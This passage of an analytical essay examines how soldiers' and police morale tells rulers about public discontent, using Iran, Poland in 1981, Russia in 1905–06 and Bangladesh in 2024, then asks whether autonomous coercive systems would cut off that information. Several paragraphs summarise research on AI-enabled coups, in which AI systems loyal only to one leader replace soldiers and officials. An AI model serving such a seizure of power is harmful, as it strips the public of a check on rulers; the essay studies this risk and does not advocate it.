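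The authorities also told their forces whom they were fighting. Official accounts described protesters as agents of foreign powers, and a Telegram channel with more than 400,000 subscribers published videos that supposedly showed rioters burning mosques and killing children. A Basij member who believed this would have repeated the leadership's own propaganda back to it, reporting that ordinary Iranians supported the government and foreigners were making trouble.

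Margulies and Stranger note that the government seemed reluctant to use the regular army, the Artesh, against the crowds, although it sent troops to secure some places. Iran's leaders may have known or guessed that conscripts sympathised with the protesters. They could also have had other reasons, such as believing that the Basij were better at the job. No published evidence shows what the leaders had read about either force.

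When soldiers are insulated from the public's hardships, a ruler loses more information in the months before a protest than during it. In those months, he could otherwise learn from a soldier's family that prices had become unbearable. Once crowds fill the streets, he can see that people are angry without a report on the soldiers' mood. The loss is also hard for him to notice. In the earlier numerical example, public discontent doubled while the reported figure fell, because fewer soldiers shared the public's conditions.

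### Poland's postponed recruits

In the autumn of 1981 the Polish army delayed drafting new conscripts, who would have come straight from civilian life. Solidarity, an independent trade union that grew out of the strikes of August 1980, had about ten million members by then. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the prime minister and defence minister, also became head of the Communist Party in October. He imposed martial law on the night of 12 December.

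In October 1981 the Polish government announced that conscripts due to go home would serve another three months, because the country needed experienced soldiers to help it prepare for winter. The CIA's *Measures Taken to Ensure the Reliability of Polish Conscripts* (1982) gives a different reason, which came from a former officer of the Polish General Staff. Conscripts served for 24 months, and new recruits replaced about a quarter of them every April and October. The men due to leave had joined in October 1979, before Solidarity existed, while their replacements had been civilians throughout the movement's existence. In many places churches were asking men of draft age to swear that they would never use weapons against workers. The army's leaders doubted that they had time to train the new conscripts before they needed them.

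According to the same officer, the army had already planned in the spring to keep new conscripts apart from the rest. Units that would act against Solidarity in their own area were to receive recruits from elsewhere. Battalions were to put all their newcomers in one company to keep them from influencing the older men, although this damaged training. He was not sure how far the army carried out the plan for separate companies.

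The evidence for his account of the motive is fairly strong. An appeal to soldiers, cited in Przystanek Historia's *Zamach grudniowy*, claimed that the government was keeping them in uniform because Solidarity's programme threatened the Party, and the historian judges that its writer guessed correctly. A man in Wrocław told a local newspaper that the army had extended his service in 1956, supposedly to help the economy, while preparing the men to hang workers. The army also turned recruits away, which a need for more hands over the winter would not explain.

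The official reason was still partly true. *Polish Peculiarities* (Coughlan 1999) describes the small military teams, including men whose service the army had extended, that went to rural districts from 26 October to check heating, transport and supplies. The teams also placed soldiers around the country before martial law, so the winter work overlapped with preparations for it. The CIA's informant added that the delay applied generally to the ground forces, while the navy, the air force and the air defence forces took in recruits as usual.

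It is less clear whether the army kept the more reliable men. Coughlan found a report of August 1981 in which career officers assessed how their men might behave in a confrontation with Solidarity. The newer draftees seemed more reliable to them than the men about to leave, who did not want to fight a society they would rejoin within weeks. This contradicts the reasoning the CIA reported. However, a note in Coughlan's paper dates the research to the autumn of 1980, and the recruits of October 1981 would have lived through another year of Solidarity. The extension also delayed the older men's return to their neighbours by three months, which may have made them more obedient for a while, or angrier.

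### What the army's own polls showed

The Polish army had better information about its soldiers than most governments have, because its political administration regularly commissioned opinion polls of officers and conscripts, many of them anonymous. In September 1980 researchers polled 2,500 men, and about 65% thought strikes were justifiable in extraordinary circumstances. In a civilian survey, 46% supported the strikes and 48% did not. The questions differed, but a leader who assumed the nation shared the soldiers' views would probably have overestimated support for the strikers.

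The soldiers' opinions then hardened. The reports that Coughlan read give these figures for what soldiers thought of strikes as a form of pressure.

| | Officers, 1980 | Officers, 1981 | Conscripts, 1980 | Conscripts, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should forbid all strikes | 16% | 43% | 7% | 28% |
| Some strikes can be justified | 63% | 48% | 61% | 58% |
| Every strike can be justified | 17% | 3% | 23% | 7% |

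The report with the 1981 figures dates from November, after the army had postponed the new intake, so the absence of recruits may have affected the results. The effect can't have been large, because newcomers would have made up about a quarter of conscripts in a normal year. Even if none of them had wanted to forbid strikes, and the other men had answered as they did, the total would have been 21%, still three times the figure for 1980.

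The polls do not seem to have misled Jaruzelski about the direction of public opinion. Przystanek Historia's *Czemu stan wojenny wprowadzono dopiero w nocy z 12 na 13 grudnia* says that support for Solidarity had visibly fallen among the public too. But soldiers had some reasons of their own for impatience. Coughlan attributes it to the Party's incompetence, Solidarity's growing radicalism and the danger to the army itself, including from Soviet intervention.

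Jaruzelski seems to have used the information mainly to decide when to strike. Coughlan, drawing on Jaruzelski's memoirs, writes that by late November reports from the ranks had persuaded senior officers that they had to use the army while it could still act. Coughlan believes that Jaruzelski still hoped to avoid martial law, while Przystanek Historia argues that he was ready to use force from October but feared that the operation would fail. On either view, news that soldiers were growing restless gave him a reason to hurry but none to give way to Solidarity.

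The forces deployed that night obeyed their orders. The historian Tomasz Kozłowski puts them at 80,000 soldiers and more than 60,000 militiamen and secret policemen. TIME's *The Darkness Descends* reported that the army appeared loyal even though many of its draftees sympathised with Solidarity. A week later, army researchers interviewed soldiers on duty in Gdańsk and Katowice, and most said they accepted martial law as the only way to avoid a national tragedy. Those interviews are weaker evidence than the earlier anonymous polls, because few conscripts would tell an army interviewer that they opposed an operation they were still carrying out.

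### What did Russian soldiers respond to in 1905 and 1906?

A ruler can misread an army even when it is full of peasants' sons and he has done nothing to insulate it from the public. Russian soldiers repressed civilians from January to October 1905, then mutinied until early December. They shot civilians again that month, mutinied from May to July 1906, and abruptly stopped. The historian John Bushnell notes in *Mutiny amid Repression* that they were largely the same men, and that their own circumstances had not changed enough to explain two such reversals in ten months.

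The first wave of mutinies followed the October Manifesto of 17 October 1905, in which Tsar Nicholas II promised civil liberties after a general strike. Bushnell counts 211 mutinies by the end of the year, affecting a third of the infantry units in European Russia. He includes only cases in which at least eight soldiers resisted orders together and used or threatened force. Many other units had stopped obeying without going that far.

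| 1905 | Workers on strike | Peasant disorders | Mutinies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 518,752 | 219 | 17 |
| November | 325,534 | 796 | 130 |
| December | 433,357 | 575 | 66 |

Bushnell argues that mutinies and peasant disorders rose and fell together because soldiers and peasants both rebelled when the government's authority seemed to have collapsed, and submitted again when it seemed intact. Poverty and harsh treatment were constant in the villages and the barracks, yet peasants and soldiers seldom rebelled. A minister who saw these figures might instead have concluded that soldiers were expressing their villages' anger.

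His main evidence is the timing of the reversals. In 1905 soldiers mutinied after a general strike paralysed the country. In 1906 they mutinied after the new parliament, the Duma, opened, which caused excitement but no upheaval in the cities. The events were very different, but soldiers took both as signs that the old authorities had lost their power. Soldiers also insisted that the October Manifesto had freed them from discipline, although it did not mention the army. One soldier in Moscow threw a pillow at his regiment's chaplain for saying that it did not apply to them.

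The grievances were real. At Kronstadt in October 1905, sailors asked for shorter service, better pay and food, and permission to walk in the public parks, where signs barred both them and dogs. Bushnell argues that such grievances led to rebellion only after men had stopped believing that they would have to obey. A ruler who judged his soldiers by their conduct would therefore have thought them content in September and desperate in November, though their lives had hardly changed.

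A ruler would also have had trouble learning from the effects of his own decisions. After a riot at Kronstadt, the government planned to try the rioters under wartime law, which allowed the death penalty. Workers in St Petersburg went on strike in protest, and the government gave way on 5 November. According to Bushnell, soldiers saw the retreat as more proof that authority had gone, and the number of mutinies roughly doubled from the first half of November to the second. The ruler might easily have taken this to mean that his soldiers wanted larger concessions.

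The war minister, Alexander Rediger, misread the cause of the mutinies. On 12 November he told the Tsar that the army was falling apart and that it had to send the reservists home because they were the dissatisfied element. The army released about 240,000 men. Yet reservists had inspired only 11 of the 50 mutinies in European Russia between 18 October and 15 November, and more mutinies took place after the releases began than before. Rediger was right that the army was in danger, but he blamed the reservists, perhaps because those then seizing trains in Manchuria were so conspicuous.

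Bushnell's study concerns what soldiers did. Knowing what they said in private might remove much of this problem for a ruler, but not all of it. Kronstadt had food riots in the summer of 1905, months before the Manifesto. Frank reports from the barracks that summer could have shown how much the men resented their officers, but not when they would act on it, because that depended on events outside the army. The grievance and the outside events also call for different remedies. Better food would address the grievance, but according to *Mutiny amid Repression* soldiers became obedient again when they believed the regime had beaten its enemies.

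### Bangladesh, August 2024

Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled at most a day after learning that her soldiers would not act for her. Student protests had begun in July over a court ruling that reserved government jobs for certain groups. The ruling was overturned, but the protests became a movement to remove her. Reuters spoke to ten people, many of whom asked not to be named, about her last days in power for *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024).

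| Date | What happened | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 3 August | The army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, tells hundreds of officers that they must protect lives and be patient. | The army's spokesman |
| Sunday 4 August | At least 91 people die in clashes, and the government declares a nationwide curfew. | Reuters |
| Sunday night | Zaman and his generals decide that troops will not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. | Two serving officers |
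| After that meeting | Zaman lets Hasina's office know that his soldiers cannot enforce the lockdown. | An Indian official whom others had briefed |
| Monday 5 August | Crowds defy the curfew. Hasina decides in the morning to leave, and flies to India around midday. | The Indian official and Bangladeshi sources |

The army's spokesman confirmed that the generals met on Sunday evening but called the meeting routine. The most important claim, that Zaman told Hasina's office what his troops would not do, comes from a foreign official who was not present. The Japan Times (2024) published the same Reuters account, so it is not independent confirmation. India's foreign minister told parliament that Hasina decided to resign after meeting leaders of the security establishment, which is consistent with that account but does not establish what Zaman said or when.

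The message came too late to help her change course. By then, at least 241 people had died in the protests and the crowds wanted her gone. She learned from the refusal to enforce a curfew that she could not use the army, but she did not learn which policy had turned people against her or what they would accept instead.

The crackdown itself caused some of the soldiers' discontent, so she could not have learned of it earlier. Sakhawat Hossain, a retired brigadier general, told Reuters that there was a lot of uneasiness among the troops because they were out on the streets and could see what was happening. Soldiers can complain about a tax as soon as their families have to pay it, but they can't report their horror at shootings until the shootings have begun, and by then the ruler may have no peaceful way back.

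But the army had given some warning on Saturday. Hasina's government declared the curfew the next day, so either nobody told her what Zaman had said to his officers or she did not believe it would affect his obedience. She may have trusted him because he was related to her by marriage. An army chief also has a reason to keep quiet about his men's mood until he has decided what to do. If he reports it early, the ruler may suspect him of disloyalty and replace him, as Mao replaced Peng Dehuai.

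A report from July might have been more useful. Young people badly wanted government jobs because so many were unemployed, and soldiers with siblings looking for work could have told their officers how bitter young people were about the quotas. Reuters does not mention any system for collecting such opinions. The Polish army, by contrast, had been polling its conscripts for more than a year before Jaruzelski sent them onto the streets.

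### Do conscript armies behave differently?

*Divided loyalty*, Paul Johnson and Max Margulies's study of 36,000 protest days, found that conscription did not make violence less likely, and that governments with conscript armies were more likely to deploy soldiers. Neither result is what one might expect if conscripts share the public's feelings. The study found only weak evidence that armies which enlist a larger share of the population are less violent. Margulies and Stranger attribute even this to small, exclusive armies being especially violent, rather than to large ones holding back.

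Cebul and Grewal showed in an Algerian experiment that reminding people of conscription made them readier to protest. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, their comparison of countries from 1945 to 2013, reports that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood of a nonviolent campaign beginning in a given country and year, after controlling for other likely causes. Campaigns against governments with conscript armies were also larger and more likely to succeed, and security forces defected more often.

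These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Cebul and Grewal studied whether a campaign started, which depends on what protesters expect soldiers to do. Johnson and Margulies studied what soldiers did once people were protesting. Soldiers may be less sympathetic than protesters expect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that we compare 1,000 years of government in countries with volunteer armies to 1,000 in countries with conscript armies. Campaigns begin in 20 of the years with volunteer armies and 40 of the years with conscript armies, and each campaign lasts 50 days.

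| | Volunteer armies | Conscript armies |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 20 | 40 |
| Protest days | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Days on which the army is deployed | 30 | 100 |
| Days on which soldiers use violence | 15 | 50 |
| Violence per deployment | 50% | 50% |
| Campaigns in which part of the army defects | 1 | 4 |

Conscription doubles the number of campaigns here, and conscripts are as violent as volunteers whenever the government deploys them. Defections can still be twice as common per campaign, because one defection may decide a campaign without much affecting average violence over thousands of days. With such figures, activists could rightly expect a conscript army to be more likely to change sides, but not less likely to shoot on any particular day.

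Neither study shows that conscription itself causes these differences. Countries that draft soldiers may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, a country with tense borders might keep both a draft and a large army that is always available for use at home.

The studies also did not measure what rulers learned from their soldiers, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that soldiers' mood is a useful warning. But they do limit how strong that claim can be. Cebul and Grewal found more protest campaigns in countries with conscript armies. There should be fewer if conscription gave rulers much better warning and they responded by dropping hated policies. Either the warnings had little effect, or conscription encouraged protesters enough to outweigh it.

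The finding that conscripts are no less violent is ambiguous in a different way. It could mean that conscripts feel no particular sympathy for protesters, in which case a ruler would learn little from their mood. It could also mean that rulers know the mood of their troops well and send only the units that will obey, and only when they will obey. Jaruzelski tried something like this in 1981, when he kept back the new recruits and struck before the rest became unreliable. Statistics on violence would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need the mood reports and a record of which units the ruler decided not to send.

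## Would autonomous soldiers and police cut off this information?

A ruler whose soldiers could not refuse orders would never have to plan a crackdown around their mood, as Jaruzelski had to in 1981. An *autonomous coercive system* is a weapon, robot or policing system that can use or direct force without a person deciding each act. Unlike a soldier, it has no relatives who write to it about problems such as the price of fertiliser. A ruler who replaced his soldiers and police with such systems would remove a limit on his power, and he might also stop hearing what his policies were doing to people.

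The claim that he would lose information he needs rests on five premises:

1. Enforcers tell rulers something that other sources do not.
2. Machines have no families or grievances to report.
3. The people who still work in the security forces are too few, or too unlike the public, to stand in for it.
4. No other source fills the gap.
5. The ruler still needs to know what the public will bear.

If any one of them is false, the claim fails.

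### Four warnings about obedience

In *Reflections on Violence*, an essay she later expanded into the book *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which depends on weapons. She argued that governments always have better weapons than their subjects, but that these help only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. During the Hungarian Revolution, she noted, weapons changed hands within a few hours. In her view, even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and their informers. She thought only robot soldiers could end this dependence on other people, because they might let one man with a pushbutton "destroy whomever he pleases".

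Her subject was the check, but one of her remarks also bears on information. She wrote that regimes have often survived long after losing their power because nobody tested them, and that the loss often shows only in a direct confrontation. An order to fire on a crowd is such a test when people have to carry it out. Machines would fire whether or not anybody still supported the ruler, so he would lose the late warning of a refusal as well as the early warning of grumbling.

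In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, considered what dictators might do with autonomous weapons. She started from the theory, associated with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that a leader survives by rewarding a coalition of supporters. A leader who automated oppression would no longer have to reward the people who carried it out, or fear their dissatisfaction. Roff granted that a population might eventually rise up against the machines, but thought even a few leaders who succeeded with them would attract imitators.

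*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes two ways in which human security forces tie a government to its people. The forces can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government, or let others do it, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Both limit what a government can do, and a government that wants to avoid being overthrown also has to find out what is harming its soldiers' families. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A handful of people could then seize power without winning over anyone else.

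All four warnings are about the check, and the machines only have to obey for them to come true. The claim about information depends on all five premises, so it can be false even where the warnings are right.

### What machines did in 2026, and what people did

Police forces have automated surveillance far more than the use of force. During Iran's protests in January 2026, the police circulated a video called "Identifiable Sounds", in which drones hover outside apartment windows to find people chanting "death to the dictator". Officers then put warning stickers on the doors and arrest some of the residents, according to Stephen N R's *Drones, automation and speed*, a Gulf News article that relays CNN's reporting. The police made the video to frighten people, so it is better evidence of what they wanted residents to believe than of how often drones caught anyone.

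The authorities also used phone locations, facial recognition and intercepted messages to compile lists of suspects, and sometimes identified the wrong people, according to CircleID's *Iran Expands Digital Dragnet After Crushing Protests*. But security officers made the arrests, raiding homes and workplaces across the country. By February, human rights groups thought they might have detained more than 50,000 people, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. Months later, officers were still doing this work in person. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad ushers in* (2026) describes investigators interrogating a 21-year-old engineering student, security forces dragging a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and intelligence officers repeatedly visiting the family of a woman in Istanbul to pass on messages about her Instagram posts.

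China has put more robots on the street. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes wheeled robots at intersections in Hangzhou that politely warn riders without helmets. They have no gun and cannot arrest anyone. The maker, SUPCON, says nearly 50 of them work in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. It also says the 15 in Hangzhou have issued more than 170,000 warnings since May, a figure Reuters could not verify. In the Bantian area, a robot police station opened in September with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and patrol vehicles. The authorities there say the machines assist officers and do not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*.

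Some machines come closer to using force by themselves. In *How to catch a baddie*, Tay (2026) reports seeing a robot dog at a police trade fair in Jiangsu that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife. Its maker, Nexwise, has trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations and has sold its robots to 30 Chinese cities. If the dog works as described, it is an autonomous, non-lethal coercive system. The sales do not show that police in those cities let it fire without asking an officer, or that it works as well on a street as in an exhibition hall. In *Robotic dog plays officer*, a report on the same fair for the state-run Global Times, Zhao (2026) describes patrol drones that take off and land by themselves, but also a robot that a person steered to remove a bomb.

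The state arms company NORINCO is testing a humanoid robot called Fuxi for crowd control. It carries a shield and a baton, and its developers trained it on the movements of armed policemen. An operator can control it remotely, and nothing NORINCO has shown publicly suggests that it decides for itself when to use force, according to a Kyodo report summarised by Finance.ua. It is meant to patrol alongside the armed police.

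*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments already use, from licence-plate readers in the United States to China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It covers only systems for surveillance, prediction or controlling information, so it cannot show how common armed robots are. It found that weak compliance by users can nullify human oversight. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it provides no check, but he is as good a source of information about public discontent as before, because he still goes home to his family and hears what they think of the government.

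Machines may do some police work badly for a long time. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, doubts that such a weapon could read a person's intentions, choose a proportionate level of force or talk someone out of violence. Its predictions about what machines will never do may turn out to be wrong. Lawful policing requires these skills, but a ruler who only wants to clear a square does not need a machine that can tell peaceful marchers from violent ones. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly, but a ruler willing to massacre protesters is unlikely to comply.

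In 2026, even the governments that have automated the most still employ many people to arrest, question and guard others. But the automation so far may change what those people learn. A traffic policeman talks to ordinary drivers all day. If robots replace him and he joins a squad that raids homes, he will meet fewer people, and most of them will be too frightened to tell him anything.

### What would the ruler stop hearing?

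Soviet and Chinese soldiers gave their governments reasons and first-hand detail that other sources lacked, though seldom the first news of a crisis. Enforcers therefore add some information, and how much a ruler loses by replacing them with machines depends on what he was learning from them. Poland's government, which polled its conscripts, would have lost a good deal. Iran's would lose much less by replacing Basij members who repeat its own claim that protesters are foreign agents. Rulers who already distrust their troops and isolate them from the public probably have the strongest reason to buy machines, and they have the least information left to lose.

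A policeman learns about the public both by watching it and by belonging to it. A robot can observe other people's grievances but has none of its own. From SUPCON's 170,000 warnings, Hangzhou could work out at which intersections riders most often ignore the helmet rule, but not whether those riders are careless, poor or angry at the police. A policeman on the same corner may know what a helmet costs because he has bought one for his own daughter.

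An engineer could try to supply the missing information by programming a machine to use what farmers said or did in the past to predict how they would feel about a levy. The ruler would learn what usually makes farmers angry, but not whether this levy had done so, unless someone also gave the machine current news from the villages. His source would then be that news, which the machine would only summarise. If a machine refused an order, he would learn something about its programming but little about the public.

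### Could 2,000 technicians stand in for the public?

People have to build, program, repair and direct the machines, and those people have families. Suppose a ruler of 50 million people employed one internal security officer for every 132 of them, the ratio Greitens gives for Taiwan, or about 380,000 officers. Suppose machines then let him manage with 2,000 technicians.

So few people may seem unable to represent a country, but their number is not the problem. For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is about

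1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of the public that is discontented. If *p* is 30% and *n* is 2,000, the margin is 2 percentage points. A ruler who chose his technicians by lottery, and to whom they spoke frankly, would come that close to the truth 95 times in 100. All 380,000 officers would narrow the margin to less than a fifth of a point, a precision he has no use for.

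But the ruler would not choose these few technicians at random. They would control the weapons that keep him in power, so he would vet them carefully and pay them well, and both measures would make them unlike the public. Suppose that a discontented person is only a quarter as likely as a contented one to get and keep such a job. When 30% of the public is discontented, about 10% of the technicians will be. If the ruler assumes that the public feels as they do, he will be wrong by 20 points, about the typical error from asking five people chosen at random. The army in the earlier example was off by only 4 points before officers softened its complaints, about the typical error from asking 130 people chosen at random.

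A ruler could try to correct for the vetting. If he knows that it makes discontented people a quarter as likely as others to serve, he can multiply the odds of discontent among his technicians by four. The last column of the table shows the result, again with invented figures.

| Situation | Discontented public | Discontented technicians | His corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 30% | 10% | 30% |
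| Hardship spreads, and technicians suffer with everyone else | 60% | 27% | 60% |
| Hardship spreads, and he dismisses more of the doubtful technicians | 60% | 13% | 38% |
| Hardship spreads, but high pay shields the technicians | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The correction works perfectly in the first two rows, so vetting alone need not cut him off from this information. It fails when he tightens the vetting in a crisis without measuring by how much. It fails completely when the technicians' pay protects them from whatever is making other people angry, because the correction cannot recover a grievance that none of them feels.

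Their working conditions also make them a worse source of information. A commenter on Roff's post in Duck of Minerva pointed out that the remote operators of riot robots could be fewer than riot police, that their superiors could supervise them closely through digital records, and that they could work in a few places where a small number of armed loyalists could manage them. The commenter was describing a way to control operators, but it would also discourage them from saying what they think. Concentrating them also reduces how much information their opinions provide. If 2,000 technicians work in ten centres, and only 5% of the variation in their opinions comes from the centre they work in, their opinions provide about as much information as those of 180 people questioned separately.

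Technicians would also be less troubled by their work than soldiers. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), concedes that a tyrant still needs people to build, program and maintain his drones, but argues that a programmer or electrician can justify his job in a violent state much more easily than a soldier or secret agent can. A programmer who has never been near a crowd may feel none of the unease that troops in Bangladesh felt on the streets.

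A ruler could keep this source of information by choosing the operators of his machines by lottery, as Thailand chooses some of its soldiers. He would then know what the public thought, but he would also give control of his weapons to a random sample of the people he was worried about. Most rulers would prefer vetted technicians and accept knowing less about public opinion.

### Might other sources make up for it?

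Polls, citizens' complaints and surveillance might fill the gap. If they filled it completely, the ruler would lose no information by replacing human enforcers. The governments that buy patrol robots are also buying cameras. According to a China Daily report that Tay cites, Chinese spending on information technology for public security rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025. A state could therefore hear less from its police while learning more about its citizens.

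But automated force could also make the other sources less reliable. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, thinks that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power with little or no use of it. If he is right, fewer people will march, and people will be more careful about what they tell a pollster or write in a petition. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, *q* would move closer to 1, and cheering crowds would be even weaker evidence of support. Earlier rulers could also listen to soldiers, who were somewhat franker than frightened citizens, but a ruler with automated forces would have only the citizens to listen to.

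### Would he still need to know?

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a ruler who no longer depends on people's obedience no longer needs to know their mood. Hume argued that soldiers' opinion matters because they have the force. When machines have it instead, soldiers' opinion no longer matters, and the public's opinion matters less, since it mattered largely because it could spread to the soldiers.

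Gehlbach and colleagues' model, with a private report added as before, can be used to quantify the objection. The most repressive ruler in the earlier table, whose cost of mobilising troops was 0.2, gained about 0.09 from a truthful report. If machines cut that cost to 0.02, he would gain less than 0.01. The moderately repressive ruler, who gained about 0.17 when mobilising cost him 0.6, would now gain about 0.01. In this model a report can never be worth more than the cost of the coercion it might save, so knowing the public's mood becomes nearly worthless as that cost approaches zero.

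The model assumes, however, that power is worth the same to a ruler whether his subjects work hard or not at all. Suppose a grain levy brings him 0.2. If people will not bear it, they sow less, hide their grain and damage the machines, and he loses 0.3 however many robots he has. The chance of this is 57%. Without a report on whether they will bear it, he keeps the levy, because the expected loss of 0.17 is smaller than the gain. With a truthful report, he drops it in the 57% of cases where it would leave him 0.1 worse off. The report is therefore worth about 0.06 to him, even if coercion itself causes him no loss.

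The reply to the objection therefore depends on whether people can still impose a loss like that 0.3. Arendt believed they could even under Stalin. She thought the most convincing explanation of why his successors relaxed their rule was that Stalinist officials had realised more terror would lead to "a paralysis of the whole country", rather than to an insurrection, which terror prevents very well. She offered this interpretation without documenting it. The Soviet peasants who cut back their sowing during the Civil War are firmer evidence that people can hurt a government without fighting it.

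Iran's government had the same difficulty in 2026. It won control of the streets in January, but in February it was still trying to cope with a falling currency and record inflation, partly by rationing food with cards, Glavcom reported, citing the Associated Press. On 16 September, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their shops to mark the anniversary of the death of Mahsa Amini, which had set off the protests of 2022. Security forces deployed across the cities in response, according to Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike on Mahsa* (2026). Iran International, an opposition outlet based abroad, relied on videos and messages from the public. A robot could perhaps force a shopkeeper to open his shop, but it is harder to see how it could make him order stock he does not expect to sell, or stop an engineer from emigrating.

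A ruler can also learn of discontent from shops closing, without any soldier's help. But shops close after people have already decided that they will not bear the policy, and he may not learn about unsown fields until even later, at the harvest. To adjust the policy before it harmed him, he would need an earlier source.

Taxes give a ruler a similar reason to care. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Such a government needs to know less about the people it rules, though it still has to keep the army and the elite content. Kulveit and colleagues expect other states to become more like these if AI does most of the work and so generates most of the tax revenue. In the example above, the loss from a hated levy might then fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The ruler would gain from the levy even if people hated it, so he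 would keep it whatever the report contained, and the report would be worth nothing to him.

Rival leaders would give a ruler less reason to follow the public mood if AI systems replaced soldiers and police. In the past, a general planning a coup could hope that crowds would welcome him, so a ruler had to know how ready they were to do so. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, a rival who controlled the AI systems would not need the crowds. The ruler would then learn more about threats from rivals by watching his own staff than by tracking public discontent.

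The same is true of his technicians. He must know whether they might switch off the machines or sell the access codes, because they now control the force. But he can learn mostly about the technicians themselves from their mood, for the same reasons that they represent the public poorly.

### Which jobs do machines take first?

Whether the ruler needs the information depends on how much of the economy machines run as well as on how much of the coercion they do. The cases differ like this:

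| | People do most of the productive work | Machines do most of the productive work |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the coercing** | He needs to know what the public will bear, and his enforcers can help him find out. | He needs to know his enforcers' mood more than the public's, as in an oil state. |
| **Machines do the coercing** | He still needs to know, but has lost his enforcers as a source. | He needs to know little about the public except whether it can damage the machines. |

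Machines would deprive a ruler of information he needs only in the lower left-hand case, and only if polls, complaints and surveillance do not make up the loss. That case requires a government to automate its police and soldiers well before its farms, factories and offices. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect that order. Street robots mostly direct traffic and issue warnings, and people still make the arrests. People also still do most of the paid work, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, wages have taken about 60% of American output for more than a century. Machines that can handle a hostile crowd may well arrive after machines that can do much of the work in an office. If so, a ruler might come to depend less on his subjects while he still had human soldiers, and hear his subjects' complaints clearly when he had little reason to act on them.

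A country need not move from one case to another all at once. A government might automate riot control in the capital, where an uprising would threaten it most, and keep human police in the countryside, where people grow the food. It would then still have exposed enforcers where hardship might hurt the harvest, but not in the capital, where a crowd might gather outside the palace.

The ruler could also misjudge which case he is in. He has just bought machines that never refuse an order, and the sellers have told him he is now safe. If he stops asking what farmers think because they can no longer overthrow him, he may not discover until the harvest that he still depends on them for food.

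## Could opinion polls and citizens' complaints replace it?

A ruler who has replaced his soldiers and police with machines can still ask the public what it thinks. Communist Poland surveyed public opinion more thoroughly than any other country in the Soviet bloc, yet in 1989 its leaders agreed to an election that cost them power.

### A polling centre under an army officer

Poland had had a state polling office, OBOP, since 1958. Bachmann (2013), in *Gleichheit und Ungleichheit in der Volksrepublik Polen*, writes that the generals who imposed martial law in December 1981 were keen to measure the public mood exactly. They let OBOP ask how far people trusted state institutions and even Solidarity, which the government had banned. In 1982 they added a second centre, CBOS, under Stanisław Kwiatkowski, a senior army officer and confidant of General Jaruzelski. CBOS mainly tracked swings in the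 public mood and forecast election turnout.

According to Sułek's *Walka o wolność publikacji wyników sondaży wyborczych w Polsce*, CBOS stamped its reports "confidential" and could publish them only once they were out of date, for example after a year and a half. The leaders could therefore learn how unpopular they were without telling the public.

Bachmann doubts that the pollsters falsified their figures, because the officials who ordered the surveys would have been deceiving themselves, and inventing numbers would have been less work than interviewing people. The pollsters did soften the commentary. In 1967 OBOP asked 1,200 men in the countryside about work on state farms, and the answers were unflattering. The report's writer did her best to make them fit what she thought her readers hoped to hear. This filtering was mild, because officials could still read the figures. The pollsters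 lost more information by leaving questions out. OBOP ran no surveys about the student unrest of 1968 or the workers' protests of 1970, which the army crushed.

People who carried out these surveys remember respondents being more willing to take part before 1990 than afterward. People had welcomed the chance to give an opinion, but market researchers later wore them out. Respondents were more careful with sensitive subjects, and many said "I don't know" or "no opinion" if an answer might get them into trouble.

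Who refuses to answer a poll also depends on who is asking. In May 1989 Solidarity supporters polled voters in Wrocław, and 91 people, about 14%, turned them away. According to Ligarski's *Sondażowy zawrót głowy AD 1989*, the pollsters counted half of these people as government voters and the other half as people who would not vote or had not decided. That was a guess, but a sensible one, since people who refuse to talk to the opposition probably don't support it. Different people would have refused an interviewer from a state institute.

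### What the leaders knew in May 1989

Early in 1989 the government and Solidarity negotiated an election in which the opposition could compete for 161 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and all 100 seats in the Senate. Sułek thinks the government agreed partly because it expected to do well. Its polls in 1988 had shown high trust in its leading politicians and low trust in the opposition. He says these polls misled it because polls under an authoritarian government are a poor guide to a free vote, and because opinion turned sharply against the government in the first half of 1989.

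By May the polls suggested the opposite. *Anatomia klęski* (Codogni 2011) reports what the centres told the Party leadership about how people meant to vote.

| Poll | Government side | Opposition | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOS, for the Politburo meeting of 23 May | 15% | about 40% | 45% |
| OBOP, 2 May | 23–25% | 45% | 30% |
| OBOP, 23 May | 23–25% | 55% | 21% |

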